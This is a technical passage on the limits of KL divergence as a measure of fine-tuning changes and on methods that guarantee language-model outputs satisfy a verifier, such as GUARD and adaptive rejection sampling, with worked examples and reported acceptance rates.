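Even an accurately measured KL divergence can be small despite serious changes to the model. Suppose 1% of a base model's responses depend on some skill, and tuning makes those responses 10,000 times rarer. KL(π‖a) is then only about 0.01, while KL(a‖π) is about 0.08. If tuning instead raises the rate of a harmful kind of response from one in a million to 1%, the two values swap. Both values are small, and a developer who measures only one direction could overlook one of these failures.

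Averaging the KL divergence over prompts can hide large changes on a few of them. If the divergence is 5 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest, the average is 0.05. Changes to abilities that the measured prompts don't require may not affect the average.

Tests on a limited number of samples can miss rare failures, so developers who need a guarantee about individual outputs have to check each one.

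### Guaranteeing a constraint

Fine-tuning alone can't guarantee that every output passes a test, because a softmax never gives a text zero probability. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) also proves that no efficient model that writes one token at a time can match every filtered distribution. The proof assumes P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. For example, a base model might write a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a verifier might keep only the outputs with correct solutions. The filtered distribution would then contain only solvable puzzles, so a model that matched it would have to determine whether a solution exists while still writing the puzzle.

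For some constraints, blocking forbidden tokens one at a time guarantees that every text passes, but it distorts the distribution. Suppose a base model begins half its texts with A and half with B, and 10% of the A texts pass compared with 90% of the B texts. If the sampler blocks tokens only when they would break the rule, half of its texts still begin with A, whereas only 10% of the base model's passing texts do.

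The method of Kim and colleagues, GUARD, combines training with rejection. It first trains the model toward the filtered distribution with the distributional policy gradient. At run time, it draws texts from the trained model until one passes. The earlier split of the α-divergence into wrong outputs and wrong proportions shows what this training achieves. For forward KL, with ρ as the trained model's validity and π⁺ as its distribution over passing texts, the split becomes

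KL(p‖π) = KL(p‖π⁺) + log(1/ρ)

Training minimises the left-hand side. On the right, KL(p‖π⁺) measures how far the accepted texts are from the filtered distribution, and log(1/ρ) determines how much sampling is needed, since each accepted text takes 1/ρ attempts on average. Neither term can exceed the total, so a forward KL of 1, for example, guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 37%, or at most 2.7 attempts per accepted text on average.

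Rejection removes the failures but doesn't change the relative proportions of the remaining answers. For the drifted four-answer model, it would lower the forward KL from 0.38 to 0.28.

Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two constraints that base models rarely satisfy. In the first, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had to include the word "amazing" in a text of 30 tokens. In the second, a GPT-2 model had to end a story with a very positive sentence after a negative opening.

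| Constraint | Acceptance rate, base model | Acceptance rate, trained model | Average attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | 0.0023 | 0.416 | 435 and 2.4 |
| Positive ending | 0.005 | 0.306 | 200 and 3.3 |

Asking the base model to use the word "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate, without any training. But the accepted texts were more repetitive and tended to put the word near the beginning. Their overlap score for two-word sequences was 0.438, compared with 0.342 for GUARD's texts and 0.315 for exact samples from the filtered distribution. The best results came from using such a prompt only to start training, when the model would otherwise produce too few passing texts to learn from.

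Training for the first task used 800,000 samples. Each accepted text then needs about 432 fewer attempts, so training saves as many samples as it used after roughly 1,850 accepted texts, not counting the computation for parameter updates. The number of attempts still varies between requests. At an acceptance rate of 0.416, about one request in 75 needs nine or more. A developer also has to decide what to do when the model is unlikely to find any passing response to a prompt.

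Other methods reduce the computation that rejection requires, without training. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) stores every beginning that can't lead to a valid text and removes its probability from later draws. The accepted texts follow the filtered distribution exactly, and the acceptance rate never falls as sampling continues. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) avoids checking every possible next token and computes weights that can correct the distortion that blocking tokens causes. Its running time grows with the divergence between the constrained and unconstrained models, so it is faster for models that already tend to satisfy the constraint.

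All of these guarantees depend on the verifier, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD can still produce undesirable texts if the verifier is wrong. Strict filtering can make such texts much more common. An acceptance rate of 0.0023 multiplies the probability of every accepted text by 435, including any that the verifier accepts by mistake. If the verifier wrongly accepts one in a million texts from the base model, about one in 2,300 filtered texts will be undesirable.
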